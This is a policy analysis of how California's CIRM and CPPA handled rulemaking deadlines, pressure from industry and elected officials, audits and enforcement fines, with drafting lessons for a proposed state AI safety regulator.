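**Emergency rulemaking** is a faster procedure that still includes some public comment. An agency normally gives five working days' notice, and the public then has five days to comment, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Electronic Submission of Notices of Proposed Action* (2020). The office has ten days to review the rules, which can take effect about two and a half weeks after the agency has a text ready.

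To adopt emergency rules, an agency must usually show that it needs to act immediately to avoid serious harm. But a statute can declare an emergency in advance, as the California Office of Administrative Law's *Emergency Rulemaking Process* explains. For example, a provision in FindLaw's *California Code, Education Code* treats one commission's regulations as emergency regulations, which expire after 180 days unless the commission completes the regular procedure. An AI measure could do the same for the agency's first rules.

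A two-year limit on emergency rules would be more realistic for a new regulator than California's usual maximum of 360 days. Emergency rules there generally last 180 days, and an agency can renew them twice for 90 days each, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *What is the emergency rulemaking process?* The CPPA's second package took 304 days from formal notice to approval, so an agency working at that speed would have to publish its permanent proposal within eight weeks of issuing emergency rules.

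The agency could save time by adopting technical standards that another body has already written. Proposition 71 required CIRM to base its first informed consent rules on those that already applied to federally funded research, and to adapt them to its own work. An AI regulator could likewise start with an established computer security standard. Its rules would normally have to name a particular edition, so a later version would not apply until the agency adopted it. Developers also help write many AI standards, so the agency should be free to reject or strengthen any part of one.

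**Longer and separate deadlines.** The CPPA put its first package of rules into effect 653 days after its first board meeting. It could have met a deadline of two years from that meeting, but not the one Proposition 24 set, which was twenty months from election day. An AI safety measure should count its deadlines from the day the board has enough members to act, and should require officials to fill seats quickly so that they cannot postpone the deadlines by leaving them empty. Each major subject should have its own deadline, with the least disputed subjects due first.

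The Chamber would prefer to delay enforcement if the agency misses its deadline, but that would reward companies for slowing the agency down. They could gain time by sending long comments and disputing its authority, whether or not they were right. A better clause would bring simple default rules into force if the agency missed the deadline. If those rules were somewhat stricter than the ones the agency was likely to adopt, developers would have a reason to help it finish. The default rules would have to be workable, though, because an understaffed agency might leave them in place for years.

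Businesses could still fairly complain if the agency punished them under rules published the week before. The measure could bar penalties for breaking a new regulation during its first 90 days, while keeping the duties in the initiative itself enforceable throughout. It could also let any resident ask a court to set a new deadline for the agency, so that enforcing deadlines would not depend on an industry group that might prefer no rules.

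The full rulemaking procedure is too slow for numbers that the agency must revise often, such as the threshold that determines which models are covered. California law already gives some agencies special procedures. One statute, reproduced on FindLaw, requires a state board only to publish notice 30 days before it acts. An AI measure could allow a similar procedure for thresholds and lists of required tests, and keep the full one for new duties and penalties.

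## Handling pressure from industry, the governor and the legislature

The CPPA proposed its automated decision rules in November 2024 and adopted a much narrower version in July 2025. In between, business groups, legislators, the governor and one of the agency's board members argued that the draft went too far. Critics of the final rules think the agency gave in to the companies it regulates, while supporters think an unelected board had exceeded its powers and accepted a fair correction. An AI safety regulator can expect the same dispute over its first important rules.

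### What the first draft covered and what survived

Proposition 24, as quoted by Consumer Watchdog, required the agency to write regulations letting people find out how a business uses "automated decisionmaking technology" and opt out of it. The measure did not define that technology, so the agency had to. The first draft required businesses that used it in certain ways to tell people beforehand, let them opt out, and explain on request how it had affected them. Some uses also required a risk assessment, in which the business weighs the dangers of its plans for personal data.

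| Provision | Proposal, November 2024 | Final rules, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered technology | Technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or substantially facilitates it | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Behavioral advertising | Opt-out rights and risk assessments, even for ads based on a business's own customer data | Not covered |
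| Training on personal data | Notice, opt-out rights and risk assessments if the system could serve certain purposes | Risk assessments for certain uses, with no notice or opt-out rights |
| Profiling of workers, students and people in public places | Notice, opt-out rights and risk assessments | Risk assessments for some profiling, with no notice or opt-out rights |
| The term "artificial intelligence" | Used in the provisions on training | Removed |

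The old definition comes from Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Board Weighs Automated Decision Rules Next Week* (2025) and the new one from Mondaq's *California Regulator Releases Updated Draft Regulations, Scales Back Proposed AI Privacy Rules* (2025). The difference matters most for software that advises people, such as a program that ranks job applicants for a manager who chooses from the top of the list. The first draft probably covered that program because it did much of the work of choosing applicants, but the final rules do not cover it if the manager really makes the decision.

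To meet the test for human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result, staff explained at the board's May 1, 2025 meeting, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript. TechEquity, an advocacy group, told the board that employers could still escape the rules by declaring their software advisory and pressing workers to approve whatever it recommended. The test partly addresses this concern, but each business applies it to itself, and the agency may never hear from one that decides it is exempt.

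Many privacy laws let people stop a business from passing their data to others. The advertising provision in the CPPA's draft also covered a shop that recommended products to its own customers based on what they had bought. Lou Mastria, who heads an advertising industry group, compared this to forbidding a shopkeeper to make recommendations, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2024).

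The draft's provisions on training were the closest to an AI safety regulator's work. For example, a business that used personal data to train a system capable of producing deepfakes of consumers would have had to assess the risks. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* lists some training among the activities that still require an assessment, so the agency kept part of these provisions even though it removed the words "artificial intelligence."

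The final rules still apply when software makes a "significant decision" about someone's loan, housing, education, job or health care. The business must first assess the risks, and it must usually let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. Even Consumer Watchdog, which called the rules watered down, acknowledged that Californians would have more protection than people in most states.

### What the cost estimates count

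Staff estimated that the changes cut the first-year cost of the automated decision rules from $834 million to $143 million, CalMatters reported. Businesses also had to pay for the package's cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The National Law Review (2025) puts the first-year saving across the whole package at about $2.25 billion, or 64 percent. The totals in the second row of the table follow from those two figures. The ten-year figures come from IAPP.

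| Estimate | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decision rules, first year | $834 million | $143 million | 83% |
| Whole package, first year | About $3.5 billion | About $1.3 billion | 64% |
| Whole package, ten years | $10 billion | $4.8 billion | 52% |

The automated decision rules therefore accounted for less than a third of the first-year saving. Much of the rest came from the audits, and part of that came from a new staff assumption rather than a change in what businesses must do. Staff had first assumed that between 10 and 50 percent of firms already used a security framework, but now assumed that all of them did, since state law already requires reasonable security. The board also gave businesses more time to complete their first audits, which moved some costs into later years.

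CalMatters also reported that 90 percent of the businesses covered by the first draft of the automated decision rules would no longer have to follow them. That figure is right only if the first draft covered every firm under the privacy law. Lisa Kim, a lawyer for the agency, told the board that at most 10 percent of those firms would still have to follow the rules. The earlier analysis had not settled on how many the first draft covered, and tested 25, 50 and 100 percent. With 10 percent remaining, the reduction would be 80 percent if the first draft covered half of the firms and 60 percent if it covered a quarter. The firms no longer covered must still obey the rest of the privacy law.

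Kim called the estimates preliminary and said staff had little time to prepare them. They measure only what businesses spend. She put a dollar value on the cybercrime that audits and risk assessments would prevent ($1.5 billion in 2027 and $66.3 billion in 2036), but not on protecting people from bad automated decisions. The economists' original assessment had found that long-run benefits far outweighed costs, according to Privacy World's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024). Jeffrey Worthe, a board member, distrusted the assessment's range, which he said ran from a $30 billion loss in the state's output to a $280 billion gain.

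### Who pressed the agency, and how

Ashkan Soltani, then the agency's director, said in 2024 that businesses and their trade groups had written 90 percent of the comments it received before it held listening sessions around the state that year. About 28 business groups spoke at the November 2024 meeting where the board considered the formal proposal, compared with about ten unions, research centers and advocacy groups.

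In its transcript of the April 4 meeting, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) reported 626 commenters in the formal comment period. Most of them, about 430, were consumers in a letter-writing campaign that supported the draft. Another 165 were industry groups and similar organizations, and only 13 were civil society organizations. Jennifer Urban, the chair, warned against simply counting comments and pointed out that 56 labor and consumer groups had signed a single letter.

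The letters from law firms had more effect than the campaign. Mactaggart, the board member who had sponsored Proposition 24, said he had read hundreds of pages of detailed objections that cited precedent and explained where the agency would lose. He listed six likely challenges:

- The cybersecurity rules told businesses in too much detail how to perform an audit.
- Risk assessments forced businesses to speak, contrary to the First Amendment.
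- The draft regulated "behavioral advertising," a term that the statute did not define.
- The rules would destroy advertising by businesses to their own customers, which he thought the Supreme Court had protected.
- The notices that businesses had to give before using automated decisions were also forced speech.
- Voters had given the agency too little guidance for such extensive rules, which made the delegation of power unconstitutional.

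He predicted years of lawsuits that would drain a young agency. He also called the draft a gift to people who wanted Congress to override California's privacy law and abolish the CPPA.

Legislators also wrote to the agency. They, business groups and the governor complained that the rules would take over decisions that belonged to the legislature, which was considering many AI bills.

Governor Newsom warned in an April letter that the rules could have "significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs," according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. He argued that the agency could meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate." The letter cannot have caused the board's April 4 decision to narrow the draft, because Newsom wrote that he was "pleased to learn" of it. But he also mentioned that his office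 had been raising the same concerns with the agency's staff for the past year. The public learned of those contacts only because he mentioned them and KQED obtained the letter.

About a week before Newsom wrote, nearly 30 unions and privacy groups had asked the agency to keep regulating AI, but their letter did not change the direction of the rules. At the May meeting, several speakers for small business groups read out the same passage from Newsom's letter. Some urged the board to take AI out of the rules, and Urban had to interrupt to explain that the new draft no longer mentioned it.

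### The case that the agency retreated

The agency weakened the draft at every stage of the last year, and the people the draft would have regulated objected most. Two of the officials most committed to strong rules, Soltani and Vinhcent Le, had left by the time the board began cutting it. Kara Williams of EPIC told the board in May that each revision had followed more pressure from the technology industry.

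The second round of cuts is the strongest evidence for this view. On April 4 the board discussed limiting the training provision to businesses that knew how a system would be used. Four weeks later, staff came back with a draft that dropped training and profiling from the opt-out rules entirely. Urban said this went further in favor of businesses than the board's guidance had, and that staff had "really cut to the bone." Drew Liebert, another member, listed everything the board had already given up and said, "I just hope we haven't gone too far." Staff told members that they could restore the deleted provisions, but all five, including Urban and Liebert, voted to send the draft out for comment without restoring them. In July the board adopted the published version unchanged.

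The agency also depended on the officials who were pressing it. In May 2025 it was waiting for legislators to approve three requests that the governor had included in his budget, one of them for enforcement. It was also sponsoring a bill on browser privacy settings much like one Newsom had vetoed the year before. Liebert said at the May meeting that he hoped the board's balanced approach would show legislators and the governor's office that the CPPA was the natural home for more of the state's enforcement work. Nobody has shown that Newsom or any legislator threatened the agency's funding or bills, but a threat would have been unnecessary if board members could see the risk themselves.

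Elected officials could also have changed the agency's duties properly, by amending Proposition 24. But an amendment must further the measure's purpose, and courts might have struck down one that took away people's right to opt out. Officials achieved something similar through private conversations and a public letter, which no court had to approve.

### The case that elected officials corrected it

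Voters gave the CPPA power over automated decisions in a few lines of a long privacy law. Mactaggart said the staff had drafted rules from these lines that would regulate nearly every use of AI that affects people, more strictly than any law the legislature had passed the previous year. "This is a privacy statute, not an AI regulation statute," he told his colleagues. He had paid for the measure and campaigned for it, so he had no obvious reason to want it weakened. Worthe doubted that voters in 2020 could have meant the agency to regulate AI when most of them, like him, knew nothing about it.

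Voters had elected Newsom and the legislators, but not the board. If five part-time appointees propose rules that their own economists expect to cost $3.5 billion in a year, elected officials can reasonably ask whether anyone gave them that power. Mactaggart also cited the agency's estimates of 98,000 lost jobs and $31 billion less investment in the early years.

Some of the objections to breadth were sound. At the May meeting Mactaggart worried that an office's electronic door cards, or a pizza delivery to nurses at a hospital, might count as profiling and require a risk assessment. Staff doubted that the delivery would count, but agreed to look at the wording again. He was less persuasive in objecting to a condition that businesses using automated hiring tools without an opt-out must ensure the tools don't unlawfully discriminate. He thought small firms could not check software made by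 others, but Urban replied that even a small business isn't allowed to discriminate.

The board also turned down the definition that industry commonly asked for, which covered only decisions made solely by software, without human oversight. It was one of three alternatives to the original definition that staff had offered. Another, which unions and consumer groups wanted, covered software that merely assists a decision. The board chose the third, which fell between the two and drew on European and Colorado law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025).

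Members who supported the cuts described them as a first step. Worthe said rules were easier to tighten later than to loosen, and that he would "rather start at a lower place than at a higher one." Philip Laird, the agency's lawyer, said the comment process had worked as intended. In July, Tom Kemp, who had replaced Soltani, called the narrowed rules the strongest in the country (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). He was promoting his own agency's work, but its critics at Consumer Watchdog had made a similar claim.

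### Evidence that separates the two accounts

The statute's wording supports the agency on some provisions and Mactaggart on others. Mactaggart said that he and his allies had copied the language on automated decisions from the European Union's data protection law but deliberately left out the word "solely," because it would have created a "huge loophole." He now wished they had kept it. This suggests that the measure allowed the agency to cover software that helps a person decide, and that narrowing the definition was a choice rather than a legal requirement. His argument on advertising was stronger, since Proposition 24 focused on businesses that sell or share data with others. The wording is less clear on training. The measure gives people rights over a business's "use" of the technology, and training happens before that use. But the separate duty to assess risks could cover training,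 and the final rules still apply it there.

Worthe's point about voters in 2020 is weaker. They approved a rule about automated technology in general, and a general term normally covers later inventions. Otherwise, every agency would need a new election whenever its industry changed.

The reasons members gave are also mixed. Mactaggart had objected for over a year, so pressure in 2025 did not change his position. Worthe said he had supported publishing the draft to hear objections, and that after reading them he thought the draft went too far in places. Urban and Liebert accepted the cuts without saying that the original had been unlawful. On May 1, before the public spoke, members explained their positions by citing costs, legal duties and deadlines, and did not mention the governor's letter. But officials rarely admit to giving in to pressure, so this omission is only weak evidence that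 the letter had no effect.

Fear of lawsuits fits both accounts. An agency that expects to lose in court should change its rules, while one that expects to win but can't afford the case is being intimidated. The lawyers' advice would show which was true of the CPPA, but Laird said they had given it to the board in confidence.

Nobody can yet measure how the narrower definition has affected consumers, because businesses do not have to follow the automated decision rules until January 2027. From April 2028 they must tell the agency each year how many risk assessments they did, and the report should show which activities required them. If the agency finds that many large employers call their software advisory while their managers almost never overrule it, the case that the narrowing was a retreat will be much stronger. If most harmful decisions turn out to come from software that acts alone,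 the narrower definition will have done consumers little harm.

The evidence so far suggests that dropping the advertising rules was a correction, since the agency had a good legal reason for it, and that the cuts to the training and profiling rules were a retreat. The agency explained those cuts mainly as a way to simplify the rules and reduce costs, and they went further than the board had asked.

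### Drafting against pressure

An AI measure should state the agency's authority over AI plainly. It could let the agency regulate the training, testing, release and use of AI systems, "whether or not another state law also addresses them." This would have answered Newsom's argument about the CPPA's mandate, Worthe's about the voters, and the complaint that legislators were already working on the subject. It would not remove every legal threat, because three of Mactaggart's six challenges rested on free speech. Courts tend to accept a duty to report facts, such as test results, more readily than a duty to express opinions about risk, so the measure should limit reporting duties to facts as far as possible. The agency should also have money set aside to defend its first rules.

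Groups that can't afford lawyers need help to take part in an agency's decisions. Proposition 103, the 1988 insurance initiative, lets people who represent consumers recover reasonable fees when they contribute substantially to a regulation or decision. An AI measure could do the same. The agency should pay for specific work, such as a technical analysis of a proposed rule, and publish what it paid for. It should exclude groups with rich donors, since some organizations that campaign on AI are well funded.

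The measure should require the agency to log outside contacts about any pending rule and to post each entry publicly within five working days. Entries would give the date, the people involved and what they asked for. The log should cover contacts with staff as well as board members, and from elected officials as well as companies, but it could exempt routine questions about how to comply. If the CPPA had kept such a log, the public would have known about the governor's objections a year earlier. Elected officials could still object, and the log would protect them from suspicion when they had done nothing improper.

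When the agency removes or weakens a protection, it should explain why before the vote. State law already requires a final statement of reasons and a response to comments, but only at the end of the rulemaking. The CPPA posted its revised draft on April 30 and its board voted on it the next day, and several advocates complained that they had not had time to read it. An AI measure could require the agency to publish each major change at least ten days before the vote and to say whether it made the change because of law, cost or new evidence. The agency should also estimate how much the public would lose and businesses would save. The same duty should apply when the agency makes a draft stricter, since companies deserve an explanation too. A short public summary of the legal risks would help, though the agency's lawyers must be able to keep their detailed advice private.

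Fixed terms would keep officials from dismissing board members over a draft rule. If the law's drafters prefer to let elected officials dismiss members freely, they could suspend that power from the formal notice of a rule until the final vote, except for misconduct. The suspension should last no longer than the year that state law allows for finishing a rule. Otherwise, members could keep their seats by never finishing one.

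## Overseeing the agency and judging its results

Rules that protect an agency from outside pressure also make it harder to correct when it performs badly. Legislators can't simply reorganize or close an agency that voters created, so much of the supervision falls to others.

| Check | CIRM | CPPA |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | State audit in 2007, controller's review in 2008, yearly financial audits, and performance audits every three years under a 2010 law | Proposition 24 does not schedule an outside performance audit |
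| Budget process | Little power, because bonds supply the money | Legislators decide on money above the guaranteed minimum |
| Courts | Upheld Proposition 71 after long litigation | Ruled that the agency broke its duty by missing a deadline, but let enforcement go ahead |
| Open meetings | Minutes list each member's votes and recusals | The agency publishes full transcripts |
| Appointing officials | Cannot quickly replace a majority of the board | Can dismiss members at will |
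| The ballot | Voters narrowly approved new money in 2020 | No vote since 2020 |

The courts served as a check on the agency, but the litigation delayed its work. The appeals court that upheld Proposition 71 said the litigation "has interfered with implementation for more than two years," as quoted in *Statement by Zach Hall, President of the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine* (Hall, 2007).

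Open meetings are cheaper, and the published record can be very detailed, as in CalPrivacy's *Meeting of California Privacy Protection Agency* (2026), a transcript of the board's May 1 meeting. But meetings show little about investigations, which take up most of the enforcement staff's time, according to *Enforcement Update* (Macko, 2026). Only an auditor with a right to see confidential files can check that work.

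### The 2007 state audit of CIRM

The Joint Legislative Audit Committee ordered an audit of CIRM in March 2006, sixteen months after the election. The vote was unanimous, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Panel orders audit of stem cell program* (2006). Critics had objected to CIRM's spending on public relations and lobbying, and to the many board members whose institutions might receive grants.

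The State Auditor published the results in February 2007. She approved of CIRM's ten-year strategic plan, which had specific goals and progress checks in the third and seventh years. But CIRM had no system for collecting the yearly data needed to measure that progress. The table groups her twelve findings by what CIRM had done about them a year later, according to the California State Auditor's *California Institute for Regenerative Medicine* (2009).

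| CIRM's response by February 2008 | Problems the auditor had found |
|---|---|
| Acted on seven | No record of reviewers' votes on grants; lost records of reviewers' conflicts; contracts awarded without competing bids, and loose travel rules; no policy for grants to companies; no conflict rules for visiting specialists; no way for staff to learn which companies had applied; a need to monitor researchers' access to inventions CIRM had paid for |
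| Partly acted on four | No system for tracking progress; vague rules on prices and on access to treatment for uninsured patients; incomplete checks on grantees; errors in the survey used to set salaries |
| Took no action on one | Doubt about whether scientific reviewers should be exempt from the state's conflict-of-interest law |

The most important problem was missing records. CIRM kept a list of reviewers who had to stay out of particular decisions, but staff had destroyed the data explaining why they added or removed names. They were following the practice of the National Institutes of Health, the federal research funder, of keeping reviews confidential. The auditor found three unexplained differences between the list and the reviewers' score sheets. One suggested that a reviewer had scored an application despite a possible conflict of interest. CIRM's director of scientific activities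 believed that her own notes would clear him, but she had not been able to find them since the office moved.

According to Consumer Watchdog, CIRM's president, Zach Hall, welcomed the report and promised to follow every recommendation except requiring the scientific reviewers to publish their financial interests.

The auditor had asked CIRM to get the attorney general's opinion on whether the reviewers would still be exempt if the board routinely adopted their recommendations. CIRM replied in 2008 that its board had never routinely adopted them and that a court had ruled the board to be the real decision-maker. The auditor's lawyers agreed that CIRM did not need to do anything more. Five years later, CIRM found in its own study that the board accepted 98 percent of its reviewers' decisions. Legislators had ordered only one audit, so the auditor had no duty to revisit the question when the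 facts changed.

### The controller's committee

Proposition 71 also set up a Citizens' Financial Accountability Oversight Committee, chaired by the state controller. CIRM must hire an independent accounting firm to audit its finances each year and send the result to the controller for review. The audit for 2006–07 raised no objections, according to CIRM (2008). The controller's staff also check the accountants' work, and found that the previous year's audit met most professional standards but left out a reference to a separate report the firm had written for management (California State Controller's Office, 2007).

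Financial audits of this kind show whether the accounts are accurate, but not whether the agency is well run. At the committee's meeting in November 2007, Controller John Chiang therefore ordered a wider review of grant management, spending, financial risk and conflicts of interest. The state had already sold $250 million in bonds (Cutler, 2007). The review found that CIRM's conflict-of-interest policies were extensive and in some respects went beyond federal requirements (California State Controller's Office, 2008). That was a fair comparison of written rules, but the main complaint about CIRM concerned who sat on its board.

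### The Little Hoover Commission's review

The Little Hoover Commission reported on CIRM in June 2009. Its chairman, Daniel Hancock, began his cover letter with praise, writing that CIRM had awarded more than $700 million and attracted another $900 million from private donors and institutions (reprinted in California Stem Cell Report, 2009).

The commission's first five recommendations required changes to the law. They would have altered the makeup of the board and given the president duties that belonged to the chair. Two days before the report's date, CIRM's lawyers wrote a memo against the proposals. They argued that the proposals would not further Proposition 71's purposes, so legislators could not adopt them without another public vote. A board subcommittee opposed all five, 8–0 with one abstention (CIRM, 2009), and the full board agreed. CIRM pointed out that legislators had recently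 sent changes to two other initiatives back to voters, who rejected both by wide margins.

No court ruled on the lawyers' view. Courts give legislators the benefit of the doubt on whether an amendment furthers an initiative's purposes, so the proposals might have survived a legal challenge. But CIRM's own lawyers had provided the reason to reject the reforms, and enacting them anyway would have taken 70 percent of both houses and then probably a win in court.

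Lawmakers and voters later acted on the commission's other ideas. According to Consumer Watchdog, it wanted regular performance audits, a way to remove board members, and open planning for CIRM's future. In 2010, SB 1064 required performance audits and a plan for when the bond money ran out. Eleven years after the report, Proposition 14 let the board recommend a member's removal.

### The performance audits

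The accounting firm Moss Adams carried out one of these audits for $230,000 before the 2020 bond measure, when CIRM was trying to raise more than $200 million from other sources. According to California Stem Cell Report, the auditors recommended a more concrete fundraising plan, better staff retention and better use of board members. They also praised the agency's "incredible progress."

These comments on management are useful, but they do not help voters decide whether the research was worth the money or whether the board chose the right projects. An audit can omit hard questions if the law requires it to cover only performance and lets the people who commission it decide what else to include.

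### CIRM's results and the promises of 2004

Hancock summarizes Proposition 71 as promising to make California the world's center of biotechnology. In *Time to Sunset California’s “Relic” Stem Cell Institute*, the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank that wanted to close the agency, accused Robert Klein of promoting it as a source of miraculous cures. The appeals court described the measure's aim as finding treatments "as speedily as possible."

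By September 2020 CIRM had awarded $2.7 billion. In that year's campaign, its supporters claimed it had contributed to more than 90 clinical trials and two approved drugs for fatal blood cancers. Stem cells became famous because people hoped they could replace damaged tissue in patients with diabetes, Parkinson's disease or spinal injuries, and neither drug does this.

By the 2020 election, the state had received only a few hundred thousand dollars in income, about 0.01 percent of the awards, though a treatment usually has to reach the market before it earns much.

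CIRM's defenders reply that medical research takes decades. That is a fair answer to anyone who expected cures by 2014, because a laboratory discovery often needs more than ten years of testing before regulators approve a treatment, and lawsuits delayed CIRM's bonds at the start. But an agency could use the same reply to excuse almost any result, so it is convincing only if the agency says in advance what it expects to achieve and by when. CIRM set such goals in its 2006 plan, which is why the missing data system mattered.

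Because Proposition 14 spreads the bond sales over at least ten years, CIRM's borrowed money should last until at least the end of 2030. After that the agency will need another source of funding, and its supporters may have to ask voters for more.

An AI safety regulator will be even harder to judge by outcomes, because ten years without a disaster could mean that the regulator worked, that developers were careful anyway, or that the state was lucky.

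### How long the CPPA took to issue fines

The CPPA could enforce the law from July 2023, but a trial judge barred it from enforcing its new regulations until February 2024. The attorney general reached only two major settlements in the first four years of the 2018 privacy law, with the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022 and the delivery company DoorDash in 2024, according to AdExchanger's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Is ‘Primed And Ready’ For Enforcement*.

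The CPPA issued its first fines about four years after the vote, to data brokers that had failed to register. These fines totaled more than $170,000 by the end of 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *California Privacy Protection Agency Publishes First Annual Report*. The first fine under the main privacy law was against Honda, in March 2025, four years and four months after the vote. That case took about 20 months, starting with an investigation of carmakers in July 2023, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Announces Its First Enforcement Settlement Against Honda*.

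The table covers the nine largest known fines to November 2026. The dates of older decisions come mostly from CalPrivacy's *Board decisions*, and the exact fines for Honda and Todd Snyder come from InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement*. Ford's fine comes from CalPrivacy's *Ford to Change Practices, Pay Fine for Adding Unnecessary Friction* (2026). The dates for FedEx, Hertz and Filson are announcement dates.

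| Company | Date | Fine | Main problem alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | March 7, 2025 | $632,500 | Demanded too much information before honoring privacy requests |
| Todd Snyder (clothing) | May 1, 2025 | $345,178 | Made people prove their identity to opt out of data sales |
| Tractor Supply (farm and garden stores) | September 26, 2025 | $1.35 million | Ignored browser signals that opt people out |
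| Ford | February 27, 2026 | $375,703 | Made people prove their identity to opt out |
| PlayOn Sports (school sports tickets) | February 27, 2026 | $1.10 million | Gave people no adequate way to opt out |
| FedEx | November 10, 2026 | $2.975 million | Falsely said it did not sell or share personal data |
| Polaris (off-road vehicles) | November 13, 2026 | $910,986 | Had a "Decline All" button that could itself set off a tracker |
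| Hertz | November 17, 2026 | $1.55 million | Ignored browser signals and made opting out too hard |
| Filson (outdoor clothing) | November 17, 2026 | $217,987 | Had widespread failures in its handling of data sales |

The nine fines total about $9.5 million, and the four from November 2026 make up 60 percent of that. The agency would have looked nearly inactive at the end of 2024, but two years later it was announcing a major case almost every week.

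The orders also require companies to change how they work. FedEx must test its opt-out tools every quarter, according to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026). Filson had to stop sharing data with advertising companies until it could certify that it was complying. Filson's fine was small because the company showed that it could not afford a multimillion-dollar one, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Such orders probably matter more than the fines to a company the size of FedEx.

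Small penalties can add up, depending on how an agency counts violations. De La Torre (2026) explains in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* that one tracker could lead a visitor's browser to send data to several companies, and the CPPA counted at least five violations for each affected visit. An AI measure should define one violation, for example as each day a developer runs a model without a required test.

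### What the cases leave out

All nine companies settled, so no court has reviewed how the CPPA counts violations or sets fines in these cases. The agency has yet to show that it can win against a large company that refuses to settle.

None of the nine is a leading technology company either. The CPPA's largest penalty so far, $12.75 million against General Motors over data from connected cars, exceeds the nine fines combined, and the agency brought that case with the attorney general and district attorneys. This suggests that a new regulator benefits considerably from working with a more experienced enforcer, and that the drafter of an AI measure should let the two share evidence and staff.

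Consumers have sent the CPPA far more complaints than it can turn into cases. The table combines totals from the first annual report, CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Update* (2025) and Macko's slides. Each weekly average covers the time since the previous row.

| Date | Complaints since July 2023 | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| About the end of 2024 | 3,797 | 49 |
| September 8, 2025 | 8,265 | 125 |
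| March 31, 2026 | 12,546 | 147 |

A complaint does not prove a violation, and one investigation can cover hundreds of complaints. The agency had "hundreds of open investigations" in September 2025, according to Perkins Coie's *A New Era of Privacy Enforcement*.

The most common complaints, though, concern deleting data, limiting the use of sensitive data, and how businesses collect and share data, while most of the large fines were about opting out of sales. One likely reason is that the CPPA's technologists can test an opt-out button from their own browsers but need a company's internal records to check whether it deleted a file. An AI regulator will face the same temptation to look for violations it can see from outside, such as a missing safety report, and to neglect what happens inside a laboratory before a model is released.

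### The deletion platform

DROP, the CPPA's data deletion website, opened on time in January 2026. By November it had more than 600,000 users, with an average of more than 200 deletions each, Smalley reported, citing Tom Kemp, the CPPA's departing director. That implies at least 120 million deletions. But the users were only about 1.5 percent of California's population, and penalties for brokers that ignored requests did not begin until August.

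DROP is the CPPA's clearest success. It lets a person do in minutes what used to take hundreds of separate requests. But the figures depend on brokers reporting honestly, and brokers that never register are not covered. The agency had brought 17 cases against brokers by November 2026. In one, a broker that promised "scary amounts of information" about people agreed to shut down instead of paying a steep fine, according to CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025*. Other penalties were small. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reported a $36,400 fine for a Virginia broker that registered late.

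Most public figures on the CPPA's results come from the agency itself, and they are not always consistent. Its 2025 annual report lists Tractor Supply's fine as $1.2 million, but its announcements say $1.35 million. The mistake is harmless, but an outside auditor would probably have caught it. Legislators can order a state audit of the CPPA at any time, as they did for CIRM, but Proposition 24 doesn't require them to.

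### Signs that a new regulator is failing

Each sign in the table appeared at CIRM or the CPPA, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agency misses a deadline before it has formally proposed anything | CPPA, July 2022 | The deadline was unrealistic |
| Enforcement jobs are empty when enforcement begins | CPPA, July 2023, with 10 percent of permanent posts filled | State hiring is slow |
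| Complaints pile up but no major company pays a fine | CPPA, end of 2024 | Investigations take time, and a court had blocked part of the work |
| Cases never involve the industry's leading companies | CPPA, to November 2026 | Larger cases take longer |
| Records of votes or conflicts are missing | CIRM, 2005–06 | Staff copied another agency's confidentiality rules |
| The agency's own lawyers rule out the reforms that outsiders propose | CIRM, 2009 | The lawyers may be right |
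| Staff weaken a rule more than the board asked | CPPA, spring 2025 | New legal or cost advice |
| Several senior posts change hands at once | CPPA, late 2026 | People find other jobs |

Michael Macko led the CPPA's enforcement division in May 2026, but by November an acting deputy director was leading it. The executive director was also leaving, and the agency had been advertising for a new head of administration.

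A single sign proves little, especially in an agency's first two years. The CPPA showed the first three and recovered. The fourth would be worrying much sooner in an AI regulator, because a regulator that oversees five companies can't claim to be starting with the easier cases. Missing records are the most serious sign however old the agency is, because no one can check for the other signs without records.

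### Reviews to write into the measure

The State Auditor should audit the agency two years after the board's first meeting and every three years after that. The measure, not the agency, should name the auditor and list the questions, including whether the agency is inspecting the right companies and whether its conflict-of-interest rules work. The auditor should have money to hire technical experts and access to confidential test results, under the same secrecy rules as the agency's staff.

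The agency should answer each audit recommendation in writing after six months and again after a year, and the next audit should revisit any the agency rejected. The measure should also let legislators enact the auditor's recommendations by a simple majority without showing that the changes further the measure's purposes. That clause would have prevented the dispute over the Little Hoover Commission's proposals. Legislators could not use it to enact their own ideas, because the recommendation would have to come from the auditor.

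**Published measures.** The text should define a few numbers that the agency must report every year, so that it can't choose only the flattering ones:

- the share of covered developers it inspected
- the average time between a serious incident report and the agency's first action
- complaints received, closed and still open after a year
- technical jobs filled and vacant
- rules due, finished and late

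The State Auditor should check a sample of these figures against the agency's files. Setting numerical targets is riskier than requiring numerical reports, because an agency told to complete 50 inspections may choose 50 easy ones.

**A scheduled vote on renewal.** CIRM's supporters chose when to return to voters and wrote the new measure themselves. A drafter could instead let the agency's guaranteed budget expire after ten or twelve years unless voters renew it, and require an audit at least a year before the vote. The official voter guide could include the auditor's summary alongside the campaigns' arguments.

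Developers could spend heavily to defeat renewal, as app companies did to pass Proposition 22 in 2020. A "no" vote should therefore leave the safety duties in force and the agency open. It could remove only the agency's special protection, so that legislators could change its budget, powers and structure by ordinary majority vote.

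## Testing the proposed California AI Safety Commission

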